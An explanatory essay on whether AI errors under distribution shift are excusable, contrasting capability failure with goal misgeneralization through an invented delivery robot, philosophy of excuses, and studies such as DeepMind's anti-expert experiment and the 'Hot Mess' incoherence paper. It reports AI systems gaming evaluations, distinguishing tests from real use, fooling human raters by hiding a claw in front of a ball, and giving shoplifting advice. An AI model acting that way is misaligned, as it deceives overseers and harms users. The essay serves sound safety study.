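# When is an AI error under changed conditions excusable? Capability failure and goal misgeneralization compared

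## Errors after conditions change, and what it means to excuse one

Most current AI systems acquire their behavior through training, in which an algorithm adjusts the system over many examples or trials until it does well on a measure its developers chose. The conditions of use rarely match those of training exactly, and a system that did well in training can cause harm in use. It can lose its competence and act confusedly, which researchers call capability failure, or it can stay competent and pursue a goal its designers did not intend, which they call goal misgeneralization. Capability failure can seem more forgivable, but whether it is depends partly on how trained systems work and partly on what an excuse is.

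### A robot trained in dry weather

Suppose a company builds a wheeled robot that carries parcels from a van to customers' doors. The developers train it through trial deliveries rather than writing instructions for every kerb and gate. After each delivery, a program gives the robot a reward of one point if the parcel reached the right address in good condition, and zero otherwise. The training algorithm then makes the actions that led to points more likely. Training produces a policy, a rule that uses the readings from the robot's cameras and other sensors to choose an action, such as turning left or setting the parcel down.

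All the robot's trials take place in one dry summer. The situations they cover, and how often each occurs, make up the training distribution. It includes pale pavements, long shadows and the occasional dog, but no rain. In October the robot starts work in a wet town. This difference between the conditions a system was trained on and those it meets in use is called distribution shift.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) illustrated the problem of changed conditions with an imaginary cleaning robot whose habits, learned in an office, might be dangerous on a factory floor. They separated cases in which the designer wrote down the wrong objective from cases in which the objective was right but the training data were insufficient or badly chosen, or the model was too simple to learn what it needed. They put distribution shift in the second group, and worried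 especially about bad decisions that are "silent and unpredictable", where nothing warns anyone that the system is in conditions it can't handle.

The delivery robot is a case of this sort. Its reward was correct. It never earned a point for a soaked parcel.

Two things go wrong in the robot's first week. On Monday, headlights reflect off the wet asphalt at a junction, the camera image resembles nothing from the summer, and the robot turns in circles in the middle of the road. A cyclist swerves to avoid it and breaks a wrist. On Tuesday, the robot steers correctly through the same rain and finds the right house, but it leaves a box of medicine on the open front step when it could easily have reached a covered porch two metres away. The rain ruins the medicine.

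### Many rules fit the same data

Tuesday's accident is the more puzzling one, because it is hard to see at first how correct rewards could have produced it. One possible policy is to put each parcel wherever it will stay in good condition, and another is to put each parcel on the front step. In dry weather the step is a good place, so both policies do the same thing at every house and earn the same points, and nothing in the summer's record favors one over the other.

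This is underspecification: the training data fit several goals or rules equally well, so that the data alone do not settle which one the system learns. The standard account comes from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They compare it to a system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations, which has a whole family of solutions and no way to choose among them. Put more formally, let P be the training distribution and let ℓ be a penalty for wrong outputs. The risk of a rule f is its average penalty,

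R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

where the inputs X and correct answers Y come from P. Training looks for a rule with low risk. Where many rules have nearly the lowest risk, training can return any of them, and rules with equal risk under P can have very different risks under some other distribution. For the robot, P is the dry summer and the other distribution is October.

The usual safety check doesn't help here. Developers commonly keep a random part of their data out of training and test the finished system on it. This guards against a system that has merely memorized its examples. But the held-out trials also took place on dry days, so a good score on them supports a promise only about average performance on future dry days.

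According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which policy a model learns depends on its inductive biases, meaning its built-in tendencies to learn some rules rather than others, and on random effects such as the starting values of its adjustable parameters. Many learners might well be more likely to learn the front-step policy, since it doesn't need to take the weather into account. That is a guess about an invented robot, though, and such guesses are often hard to make in advance for real systems.

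Chance in training affects how a system handles changed conditions more than one might expect. D'Amour and colleagues took deep-learning systems of the kind companies deploy, for tasks in computer vision, medical imaging, language and the prediction of patients' health, and trained each several times. The copies could differ only in the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, and they scored about equally well on data set aside from training. The researchers then ran stress tests, which are evaluations on specially designed inputs. Some stress tests shift the whole test set in a chosen direction (for the robot, a week of deliveries in the wet). Others change one feature of a single case and hold everything else fixed (the same house and the same parcel, with rain added). In every application, some copies held up and others did not, whereas one would expect them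 all to get worse by the same amount if the new conditions were simply harder.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a different problem, in which the training data favor the wrong rule. They cite a system for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn marks around the lesions they already suspected. The ink carried real information, so any system that did as well as possible on those data would have relied on it too. In the underspecified case, a policy that shelters parcels from the rain would have scored just as well in summer, but the company happened to get another one. It is not obvious whether this makes the error easier to excuse, because people are often excused for bad luck but also blamed for leaving something important to luck.

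### What an excuse does

In *A Plea for Excuses*, J. L. Austin (1957) distinguishes two ways to answer an accusation of causing harm. To justify an act is to accept responsibility for it but deny that it was bad, while to excuse it is to admit that it was bad but deny full responsibility, or any. If you dropped a tea-tray, you could justify it by saying that the crash prevented a quarrel that was about to break out, or excuse it by saying that there was a wasp.

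If the robot had thrown a parcel into the mud in order to brake for a child, the company would offer a justification. Nobody will argue that leaving medicine in the rain or knocking a cyclist off course was good, so for these accidents the company can only offer an excuse, admitting the harm but disputing the blame.

Philosophers have since objected that Austin's distinction between justifications and excuses is a little too neat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Criminal Law*, one objection is that a justification does not always deny the wrong. A person who harms an innocent bystander because nothing else will prevent a much greater harm to others may be justified and may still have wronged the bystander. Another objection is that a person can offer an excuse without claiming to have lost her reason. Someone who commits a crime because a gunman threatens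 to kill her pleads that she responded to the threat as well as anyone could fairly expect. This kind of excuse judges conduct by a standard of reasonable behavior. The excuses that a developer could plausibly offer are mostly of this kind, such as that a reasonably careful company would not have known either.

Austin also observed that few excuses clear us completely and that some are themselves accusations. Someone who breaks your dish, for example, may have no better defense than clumsiness. "The robot was confused by the rain" is an excuse of this kind. It may answer a charge of malice or recklessness, which nobody was likely to bring against a delivery robot, but anyone who offers it admits that the robot could not cope with rain. The cyclist will still want to know who sent it out.

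### Whose excuse, and at what moment

So an excuse always belongs to a particular party, and each of the robot's accidents involves at least three: the system itself, the developer that trained it, and the deployer, here a local courier firm that bought the robot and put it on the street. An error can be excusable for one and not for another. If the developer assured the firm that the robot had passed its tests in all weathers, the firm may have a good excuse and the developer none. If the developer stated plainly in the manual that the robot was for dry weather only, the reverse may be true.

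Excuses apply less easily to the system than to the people around it. John Gardner, in *Justification, Excuse, and Mitigation in Criminal Law*, separates excuses from denials of responsibility. "I finally lost my temper" is an excuse because it claims that the reaction was understandable. Someone who pleads that a new drug left him unaware of his own actions denies that he was responsible at all, and a person who was not responsible needs no excuse. Paul Russell, discussing P. F. Strawson, describes a similar boundary. People suspend blame and resentment toward infants and the severely deranged and take an "objective attitude", treating them as people to manage rather than reason with. A delivery robot surely isn't responsible for its actions either, so calling its confusion an honest error is a figure of speech, and any literal excuse must belong to the people around it. More capable systems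 that can give reasons for what they did may complicate this, but giving reasons does not by itself make a system a fit target for blame.

Whether ignorance excuses an error can also depend on what the person did earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, a fitness center employee who presses a wall button that he takes for a light switch. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. John has no idea that he is doing anything harmful, which seems to excuse him. But suppose he had thrown away the instruction booklet unread when he was hired. Most philosophers hold that ignorance does not fully excuse a person who is to blame for being ignorant. If John is to blame for the broken arm, it is because he threw away the booklet unread. The philosopher Holly Smith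 calls an earlier act or omission of this kind, which leaves the agent ignorant later, a "benighting act".

For an AI system, the natural dividing line between earlier and later decisions is its release. Before release, the developer chooses the training data and decides what to test, and a deployer may decide how much to ask before it buys. During use, a courier firm decides whether to send a robot out on a wet morning, and the developer decides how quickly to act on the first reports of problems. A company can be careless before release and then recall every robot within an hour, or test carefully before release and then ignore complaints for weeks.

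Two disputes in philosophy make the earlier moment harder to judge than John's case suggests. Some philosophers, Michael Zimmerman among them, argue that a benighting act is itself blameworthy only if the person knew at the time that it was wrong and what it might lead to. If he did not know, we have to look for a blameworthy act still earlier, and we may never find one. On that view, a company that honestly never thought about rain would often escape blame. Many reject this and ask what the person could reasonably have foreseen, whether or not he did foresee it. They disagree, however, about how specific the foresight must be. Some require only that John could have foreseen that somebody might get hurt, while others require that he could have foreseen the kind of event that happened. The robot's developers could easily have foreseen that a machine trained only in dry weather might do something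 harmful in the wet, but leaving medicine on an open step two metres from a porch is a much more specific event. Courts have their own standards for defective products, but they also have to decide how specific the foresight must be.

What a developer can learn before release also changes. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that reliable safety testing before release has become harder, because general-purpose models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A delivery robot does neither, so a trial on a wet street would test it well enough. But for the most capable systems, a developer who relies on a clean test result now has a weaker claim to have taken care.

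### The view under examination

One natural view is that when a system causes harm because it becomes confused in conditions it never met in training, the error is honest and the harm is excusable. On this view, harm caused by a system competently pursuing a wrong goal is not excusable, because the defect was there from the start.

Monday's accident would then be forgivable and Tuesday's would not. For the view to hold, all of the following would have to be true.

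1. People can tell the two failures apart from what the system did. If a robot that circles in a junction might equally well be pursuing some odd goal with great skill, nobody can apply the view.
2. Neither the developer nor the deployer could reasonably have known of the confusion or prevented it, for instance by having the robot stop and call for help when its surroundings became unfamiliar.
3. Competent pursuit of a wrong goal is not itself a mistake of the kind that excuses. The robot did, after all, keep doing what had earned it points all summer.
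4. The wrong goal was already present at release, and a test that the developer could reasonably have run would have revealed it.
5. The kind of failure settles the question of blame, whichever party is under judgment and whatever care that party took. This asks a lot, because one omission can lie behind both kinds. The company never ran its robot in the rain before October, and a single wet afternoon in the test yard might have shown it the circling and the soaked parcel alike.

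## Two ways to fail: losing competence and pursuing the wrong goal

### One agent, both failures

Researchers at the AI company DeepMind have produced both of the delivery robot's failures in one trained system by changing different parts of its surroundings. DeepMind's Cultural General Intelligence Team built the system to learn skills by watching others, and described it in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022). The system steers a figure through a simulated landscape of bumpy ground and obstacles, with coloured spheres placed at random. It must visit the spheres in an order that the simulation draws at random for each episode and does not reveal.

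The agent always earns one point for the first sphere it enters. After that, it earns a point for entering the next sphere in the order and loses a point for entering any other. With five spheres, an agent that guesses an order has a one in twelve chance of being right (the order counts in either direction), so it does much better by following a partner that knows the order. In training, a scripted expert that visits the spheres correctly often accompanies the agent, though it may disappear partway through the episode. The agent learns to follow the expert and to keep repeating the route after the expert has gone. A separate training signal trained the agent to predict its partner's position, but the agent earned points only for visiting the right spheres itself, never for following.

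Shah and colleagues then tested the trained agent under changed conditions. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which is a capability failure. In another test, they kept its view normal but replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always visits a wrong sphere next. The agent skilfully followed the anti-expert around the obstacles, incurring one penalty after another. This is goal misgeneralization, because the agent could still navigate and imitate but used those skills to stay with its partner, when the designers wanted it to visit the spheres in the right order.

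According to Shah and colleagues, an agent that does nothing or moves at random usually finishes with 0 or 1 point, while the agent that followed the anti-expert finished well below zero. An agent that copies the anti-expert through ten spheres gains a point for the first and loses one for each of the other nine, for a total of −8. Because the total keeps falling for as long as the agent follows, an agent that was worse at following would have lost less.

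The agent had the information it needed to stop following the anti-expert. Its past reward is one of its inputs, and Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, stress that it could observe the penalties. They wanted the agent to follow the anti-expert to the second sphere, observe the penalty there, and start exploring for itself. But in training its partner was never wrong, so the agent never gained anything by not following it.

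These scores suggest that competently pursuing the wrong goal can be worse than having no competence at all, but they don't show that capability failures are milder in general. The stuck agent lost almost nothing because this simulation has no penalty for standing still, whereas stopping in the middle of a road junction can be dangerous.

Nobody set out to make the agent follow bad partners, so this case is better evidence than most. Shah's team had to adjust some of its other examples a good deal before they worked. In one, the researchers wanted an agent to keep hoarding shields after all the monsters had gone, but at first it ran away from the monsters, so they had to make the monsters faster. The team therefore claims to show that goal misgeneralization happens, but leaves open how often.

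### From benign and malign failures to a formal definition

This distinction predates the experiment. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano divided failures in new situations into benign and malign ones. In a benign failure, the system can't handle the situation and performs poorly. It may behave erratically, or an attacker may exploit it. In a malign failure, the system stays competent but pursues an unintended goal.

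The failures Christiano called "benign" can still do harm. He compared them to security holes and human incompetence, both of which can be disastrous when the stakes are high, though he did not think every benign failure had to be eliminated. Malign failures differ, on his account, because they consistently push toward whatever the system is pursuing, at the expense of what people value.

He also admitted that the two kinds of failure can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a system predicts what a person wants and then searches all possible plans for the one that best satisfies the prediction. A small error in the prediction looks like an ordinary lapse of competence. But a thorough search will tend to find plans that score well because of the error, and the system as a whole then works against the person.

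Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) formally defined the distinction in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and presented what they call the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. In one, a video-game agent runs past the coin that had always earned its reward. Their agents, like the delivery robot, were trained by reward, a method called reinforcement learning.

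Their definition starts from a trajectory, written τ, which is the record of one run: what situations the system was in and what it did in each. It then compares two explanations of that record, an idea that Langosco and colleagues took from earlier work by Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg. Under the first explanation the system is an "agent", which here means something that acts so as to reach a goal. Under the second it is a "device", which applies a fixed rule to whatever it senses, such as "turn left at every wall". Since nobody knows in advance which goal or which rule is at work, each explanation averages over many candidates:

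p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

The first line is the agent mixture. For each candidate goal R, expressed as a reward the system might be trying to collect, it multiplies the probability that an agent with that goal would produce the record by the prior η(R), a weight for how plausible the goal was before anyone saw the record. The second line, the device mixture, does the same for each candidate rule d.

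By Definition 2.1 of the paper, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward under the new conditions is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ), on average, for the trajectories it produces there. If the reward is low and the device mixture gives the higher probability, the failure is one of capability. When the agent mixture gives the higher probability, the same quantities also show which goal fits best, since the probability of each goal R given the trajectory is proportional to p(τ | R) · η(R).

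### Ten moves in a corridor

In an invented example of the calculation, a robot stands in the middle of a corridor with ten squares on either side. In training the coin was at the right end, but now it is at the left end. The robot makes ten moves.

Let the agent mixture contain two goals, reaching the left end and reaching the right end, each with prior probability 0.5. An agent moves toward its goal with probability 0.9 and away from it with probability 0.1. Let the device mixture contain a single device, which moves left or right at random.

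Suppose the robot moves right ten times and ends up as far from the coin as possible, so its reward is low. An agent whose goal is the right end would make these moves with probability 0.9^10, or about 0.35. An agent whose goal is the left end would almost never make them. The agent mixture therefore assigns them a probability of about 0.5 × 0.9^10, or 0.17. The random device would make them with probability 0.5^10, or about 0.001. The agent explanation is nearly 180 times as probable, so the error counts as goal misgeneralization.

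Now suppose the robot makes five moves each way and ends where it began. Its reward is low again. An agent pursuing either goal would have to slip on five of its ten moves, which has probability 0.9^5 × 0.1^5, or about 0.000006. The random device still produces this sequence with probability of about 0.001, because it gives every sequence of ten moves the same probability. The device explanation is therefore about 165 times as probable as the agent explanation, so the error is classed as a capability failure.

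So far the definition agrees with common sense, but the device mixture had only one device. An obvious second candidate is a device that always goes right. We can add it and give each device a prior of 0.5.

| What the robot did | Agent mixture | Random device only | Random device and "always go right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten moves right | 0.17 | 0.001 | 0.50 |
| Five moves each way | 0.000006 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |

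The always-right device produces ten moves to the right with certainty, so the device mixture rises to about 0.5 and beats the agent mixture. The robot has done exactly what it did before, but its failure is now one of capability. The prior here is 0.5, but any value above about 0.17 would give the same result. Watching the robot for longer wouldn't change this result either. If the corridor were longer and the robot made twenty moves to the right, the agent mixture would fall to about 0.06 while the device mixture stayed at 0.5.

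In a straight corridor, a goal on the right and a habit of going right lead to the same moves. Langosco and colleagues tested their definition on a grid of 20 by 20 squares, where goals and habits more easily lead to different moves. They wrote several kinds of paths and computed both mixtures for each. In the goal misgeneralization path, the policy took the shortest route from a random start to the square where the goal used to be. In the capability failure path, it wandered at random for fifty steps and picked up its old route only if it happened to cross it, as a system might if it had memorized one route and then started somewhere else.

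The results were as expected. Langosco and colleagues report them as negative logarithms, so a lower number means a more probable record. The misgeneralizing path scored 14.1 on the assumption that an agent produced it and 30 on the assumption that a device did, which makes the agent explanation several million times as probable. The wandering path scored 72 for an agent and 69 for a device, and the method put the probability that it came from an agent at only about 0.07.

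This result tests the formula more than it tells us about trained systems, because the researchers built the answer into each path. The result also depends on how they defined a device. Their devices sensed only what kind of square lay directly ahead, and a rule with so little information will rarely trace the shortest path to one distant square from wherever it starts. With a richer set of devices, the comparison would have been closer.

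Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is of limited practical use, because it's generally hard to choose a sensible prior over goals and the sums quickly become too large to compute in complex environments. The choice of priors matters more than the sums for anyone who wants to excuse one kind of failure and condemn the other. If a company wanted Tuesday's ruined medicine to count as confusion, the formula would allow it to propose a device that puts parcels on front steps by habit.

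### Could the system have done the right thing?

Shah and colleagues take a different approach that doesn't use probabilities. They call a model capable of a task in a certain setting if people can tune it to do the task well there more quickly than they could train a model from scratch. Tuning might mean rewording a language model's instructions or giving a model a little more training. They call a model's behavior consistent with the goal of doing a task if it already does that task well in the setting without tuning.

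Goal misgeneralization occurs when, under the new conditions, the model can do what the intended goal requires, but its behavior is inconsistent with that goal and consistent with some other goal. A learned goal here is just the goal that best describes what the system does, so the model need not have desires or represent the goal internally.

Their simplest example involves no neural network. An assistant learns to book flights from Alice's past choices. It scores each flight by a weighted sum of price, number of stops and whether it flies at night, and looks for weights that make the flights Alice chose score higher than the alternatives. Once, she chose a nonstop night flight priced at 7 over a one-stop night flight at 4 and a one-stop day flight at 8. Her other choice was similar.

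Alice's real weights are −1 per unit of price, −5 per stop and −3 for flying at night. With these, the flight she took scores −10 and the others −12 and −13. But weights of +1, −5 and +2 also put her flight first, scoring it 9 and the others 1 and 3. An assistant that settles on the second set has wrongly inferred from correct examples that Alice likes expensive night flights. Offered a nonstop day flight priced at 3 and a nonstop night flight priced at 9, it will book the night flight, which Alice would like less.

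In this example, Shah and colleagues take quick tuning to mean resetting the three weights. Resetting them would be enough to make the assistant book what Alice wants, so it is capable of doing that, and its bad bookings count as goal misgeneralization. It isn't capable of choosing the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because it has no weight for that. If Alice had wanted that trip, the assistant's error would have been a capability failure.

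Langosco's definition requires that the system acted in a goal-directed way and got a low reward, while Shah's also requires that the system could have done what its designers wanted. The delivery robot's accident can therefore be classified differently under the two definitions. Suppose that after Tuesday's accident the company gives the robot a few practice deliveries in the rain and it soon learns to use porches. Then it had the capability all along, and the accident is goal misgeneralization under both definitions. But suppose its cameras can't make out a porch through rain, and only a long retraining with new sensors would help. The accident could still be goal misgeneralization under Langosco's definition, because the robot went purposefully to the front step, but under Shah's it would be a capability failure.

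The extra requirement seems right for questions of blame, because whether the system was capable of the better action makes some difference to what went wrong. But someone has to decide how quick "quickly" is, and Shah and colleagues call their definition of capability provisional. The requirement is also hard to check. The anti-expert experiment shows that the agent can still navigate and imitate, but the intended behavior also requires it to drop a bad partner and find the order by trial and error. The experiment doesn't show whether a little tuning would elicit that behavior.

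Shah's definition also covers systems that learn without reward. DeepMind's language model Gopher received ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. In each example, the computer first asked for the values of two unknowns. When Gopher was given an expression with one or three unknowns, it asked for the right values. When it was given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. It had learned the goal of asking the user at least one question.

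Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the misbehaving system does nearly as well as possible at some non-trivial task. This rules out the empty claim that the system's goal was to do whatever it did. *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, the same team's commentary on the paper, mentions a trial that did not meet this standard. The team suspected that a language model used to summarize news articles would learn the goal of stating real-world facts, and would make some up when summarizing an essay that had none. The model did sometimes invent facts, but overall it seemed to be doing "weird stuff", so the team left the case out.

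### Why the remedies differ

The distinction matters for engineering as well as for blame. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) argues that a remedy for one failure can make the other worse. It considers a system that plans its actions with two learned models. The transition model, p(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), predicts the next state of the world from the current state and the system's action. The reward model, p(r_t | s_t), estimates how good a state is. The system predicts where various courses of action will lead and picks the one whose predicted states the reward model rates highest.

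If the transition model is poor in new conditions, the system mispredicts the effects of its actions and acts incompetently. A better transition model will probably fix that. But if the reward model is wrong, a better transition model helps the system more reliably reach states it wrongly rates as good.

Suppose the delivery robot plans in this way and rates a parcel on the front step as a success in any weather. At first it handles wet roads badly and reaches the right house on only 60 of 100 rainy days, so it leaves 60 parcels to be ruined in the rain. The engineers then improve its predictions of braking and glare, and it reaches the house on 95 days. It now has fewer accidents at junctions but ruins 95 parcels.

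The argument is sound for systems built like this, but Ngo and colleagues offer it mainly to build intuition, since many trained systems have no separate part that holds the goal. In a single network trained end to end, nobody knows in general how to improve the predictions without also changing the goal.

Langosco and colleagues argue that a system can misgeneralize its goal only if its training was varied enough to give it robust skills. With too little variety, it tends to memorize sequences of actions, which fail when conditions change. So a company that varies the street layouts in training may stop the robot from getting confused at junctions, but also make it competent enough to pursue a wrong goal in new towns.

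Other kinds of variety can help with both failures. Shah and colleagues recommend training in situations where the intended goal and other possible goals require different actions, and the team that built the sphere-visiting agent suggested training it with a wider range of partners so that it would learn whom to follow. Training the delivery robot in the rain would have provided this kind of variety, since it would have lost a point for every soaked parcel. The remedies for the two failures differ, then, when engineers improve a system's skill without giving it new evidence about what the skill is for.

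### A wrong goal is not the same as a wrong reward

A system can also learn to pursue a goal its designers didn't want because they rewarded the wrong thing. Ngo and colleagues describe a system that was trained with human ratings to grab a ball with a mechanical claw. It learned instead to hold the claw between the camera and the ball. This looked like a grasp to the people watching, so they mistakenly gave it high ratings.

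Langosco and colleagues distinguish a misspecified reward from goal misgeneralization by how the bad behavior scores on the training reward. The behavior scores highly when the reward is misspecified, as the claw's did, and poorly when the goal misgeneralizes. For example, the agent that followed the anti-expert lost points under the same rules it was trained with, and the delivery robot would have earned nothing for a box of soaked medicine.

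Shah and colleagues distinguish three objectives. The ideal objective is what the designers want, the design objective is the reward or scoring rule they build, and the revealed objective is the one that best describes what the system does. When the design objective differs from the ideal one, the reward is misspecified, and exploiting that difference is called specification gaming. Goal misgeneralization is a difference between the design objective and the revealed one.

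The two failures can look identical from outside. A second delivery company might have a program that gives a point for any parcel left on the front step, without checking its condition. During a dry summer this program awards the same points as the first company's, so it can produce the same robot, and in October both robots leave medicine in the rain. To tell the cases apart, we have to work out from the two programs what each would have awarded for a wet box.

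This is easy when the reward is a few lines of code, but much harder when it comes from people. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice when someone asked how to steal from a grocery store. The model seems to have learned to be informative from harmless questions and carried on with a harmful one, which would be goal misgeneralization. But the people who compared its answers during training had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they might have rewarded this answer too. When Shah's team asked InstructGPT's developers, they guessed that some raters would have liked such answers and others would not. *More examples of goal misgeneralization* proposes to settle the matter by asking how the raters would have reacted if the model had politely declined. If they would have preferred that, the case is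 goal misgeneralization, and otherwise it is specification gaming. The team expects such questions to become harder to answer as systems grow more complicated.

A reward can be correct and still leave the agent's goal underspecified. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), researchers trained agents to reach a yellow line, then let them choose between a red line and a yellow gem. One agent went to the gem first 81 percent of the time and reached it capably, in four steps on average. When the researchers repeated the training, changing only the random seed, some agents preferred the red line, going by shape instead of color.

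It is a little misleading to say that in goal misgeneralization the designers specified the task correctly. Their reward was correct, but DeepMind (2020) used "task specification" to include the choice of training environment as well as the reward. By that standard, a company that trained its robot only in a dry summer specified the task badly even though its reward was correct, and it would still have to defend its choice of season.

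## Telling the two failures apart from behavior

Nobody can compute Langosco's two mixtures for a real delivery robot, so investigators need rougher tests. After an accident, they usually have a record of what the system did and, with luck, a copy to experiment on. They can check whether the recorded behavior suggests a goal, retrain the copy a little to find out what it was able to do, or run it many times to see whether it keeps failing in the same way.

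### Looking for a goal in the record

Shah and colleagues required three things of every example they put forward as goal misgeneralization.

1. Bad behavior: the system behaves well in the training conditions and badly in the new ones, before anyone trains it there.
2. Retained skill: it visibly keeps clear capabilities in the new conditions.
3. Attributable goal: there is some non-trivial task that it performs nearly as well as possible.

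The delivery robot's accident with the medicine meets all of these criteria. The robot ruined the medicine, it steered well through the rain, and it was close to perfect at getting parcels onto front steps. The accident at the junction seems to show only bad behavior, though that verdict depends on which goals the investigator considered. Perhaps the robot was trying to keep the bright reflection of the headlights on its left and doing so very well, which would send it round in circles. That goal sounds silly, but so does asking a user "What's 6?" The investigator can test for it by moving the light, predicting where a robot with that goal would go, and watching.

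In the video game where an agent runs past its coin, Langosco and colleagues counted a run as a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck, and as goal misgeneralization if it missed the coin but reached the end of the level. These outcomes are easy to count, but the method works only because the researchers already suspected a particular wrong goal, reaching the end of the level. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, they tested for that goal by making the coin invisible. The agent earned nearly the same reward as before, so it had probably been hitting the coin by accident on its way to the end.

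### Retraining a copy

A system can keep some skills and still lack the one it needed. Shah and colleagues define a capability by how quickly people can tune a model to show it, so the obvious test is to tune a copy of the system and see whether it learns the skill faster than a system trained from scratch.

Suppose a copy of the delivery robot learns to use porches after 30 practice deliveries in wet weather, while a new robot needs 4,000. The original robot evidently had most of what it needed to use porches. If the copy needs 3,000 deliveries, the original did not have most of what it needed. If the copy needs 800, the test gives no clear answer.

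A quick success is also ambiguous. The 30 wet deliveries may have redirected a skill the robot already had, or the robot may have learned from them that rain ruins parcels, which it had no way of knowing before. By Shah's definition, it was capable in either case. We learn less from a failure to tune the copy, because the investigator may have chosen a poor method. For example, a language model could have a skill that it shows only when the instruction is well worded.

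Retraining alone also cannot identify a wrong goal. The robot that circled in the junction might stop circling after a few practice runs on wet asphalt. In Shah's sense, it would then have been capable of crossing the junction all along, but it would still be odd to say it had been pursuing a different goal. The investigator still has to find a goal that fits the robot's behavior.

### Running the system many times

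Another approach is to give a system the same task repeatedly and measure how much its errors vary. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *The Hot Mess of AI* to study whether very capable models will fail by consistently pursuing goals that nobody intended or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal.

Their method rests on a standard result in statistics:

error = bias² + variance

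Bias is the distance between the system's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely the individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance, over a set of questions q_i:

error-incoherence = Σ variance(q_i) / Σ error(q_i)

The measure runs from 0, when the system makes the same error every time, to 1, when its errors follow no consistent pattern. Statisticians usually estimate bias and variance by training a model many times. Hägele and colleagues instead used one trained model and varied the randomness in how it generates answers and, for some tasks, the worked examples in its prompt.

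For multiple-choice questions, their main version of the formula compares probabilities:

error = D(y ‖ f̄) + E[D(f̄ ‖ f)]

Here y puts all the probability on the correct answer, f is the set of probabilities from one run, and f̄ is the geometric mean of f over all the runs, rescaled to sum to one. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term corresponds to bias² and the second is the variance. Two other versions of the formula gave similar results.

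The version for programming tasks is easier to work out by hand. There the researchers recorded whether a model's code passed each of a set of automatic checks, called unit tests. If the code passes a given test in a proportion p of the runs, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). For 30 runs on one test, this gives:

| Runs passed | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
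|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 15 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.0 |

So on a single test, error-incoherence is just the pass rate. The bottom row is a problem for anyone looking for a wrong goal, because a model that fails all 30 times scores 0 whether it wrote the same wrong program every time or produced 30 different nonsensical outputs.

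### What the study found

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of models of different sizes. They used multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), 500 programming tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench, and a set of questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. Each model answered each question at least 30 times. For GPQA and MMLU, it answered three times with each of ten sets of worked examples.

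The clearest result is that, in all these settings, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer reasoning tends to go with harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median amount of reasoning. The longer attempts were still substantially more incoherent, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

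Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent than those of small models on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the researchers call the latter trend noisy. Averaging up to 32 answers from o4-mini to the same question reduced the variance in proportion to the number averaged, without changing the bias.

According to this research, when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If this is right, a rule that excuses confusion but condemns wrong goals would excuse most serious future failures.

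The evidence for such a large conclusion is fairly thin. Hägele and colleagues did the research in the summer of 2025. Developers have since released much more capable models, and no independent team seems to have repeated the study on them. The study also covers errors in general and doesn't compare a model's behavior before and after a distribution shift, so it can't show what share of failures under changed conditions is of each kind.

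The sample sizes used by Hägele and colleagues suit general trends better than single accidents. They collected 100 answers per question from o3-mini and found that averages over all questions stabilize after about 30, but estimates for an individual question may not. Someone investigating the delivery robot wants to know about one junction, which is comparable to an individual question.

### Critics and replies

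The study drew quick criticism on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), the user RobertM objected that the researchers conflate their technical measure with the ordinary meaning of "incoherent". By that measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to everything would count as extremely coherent. One of the study's authors agreed about the broken model. Another conceded that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name for the measure. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" instead of "incoherence".

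RobertM also pointed out that a share of the error does not measure its size. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be highly incoherent by this measure, but he saw no reason to rule out that it would coherently pursue goals against his interests. The author replied that such a model would at least be unlikely to pursue the same unintended goal from one run to the next.

The table above suggests that the main result isn't trivial, at least for programming. Another reader had wondered whether it was, since harder tasks cause more mistakes and variance measures mistakes. But on a single unit test, error-incoherence falls as the pass rate falls, so a harder task would by itself lower error-incoherence, and Hägele and colleagues found that it rose.

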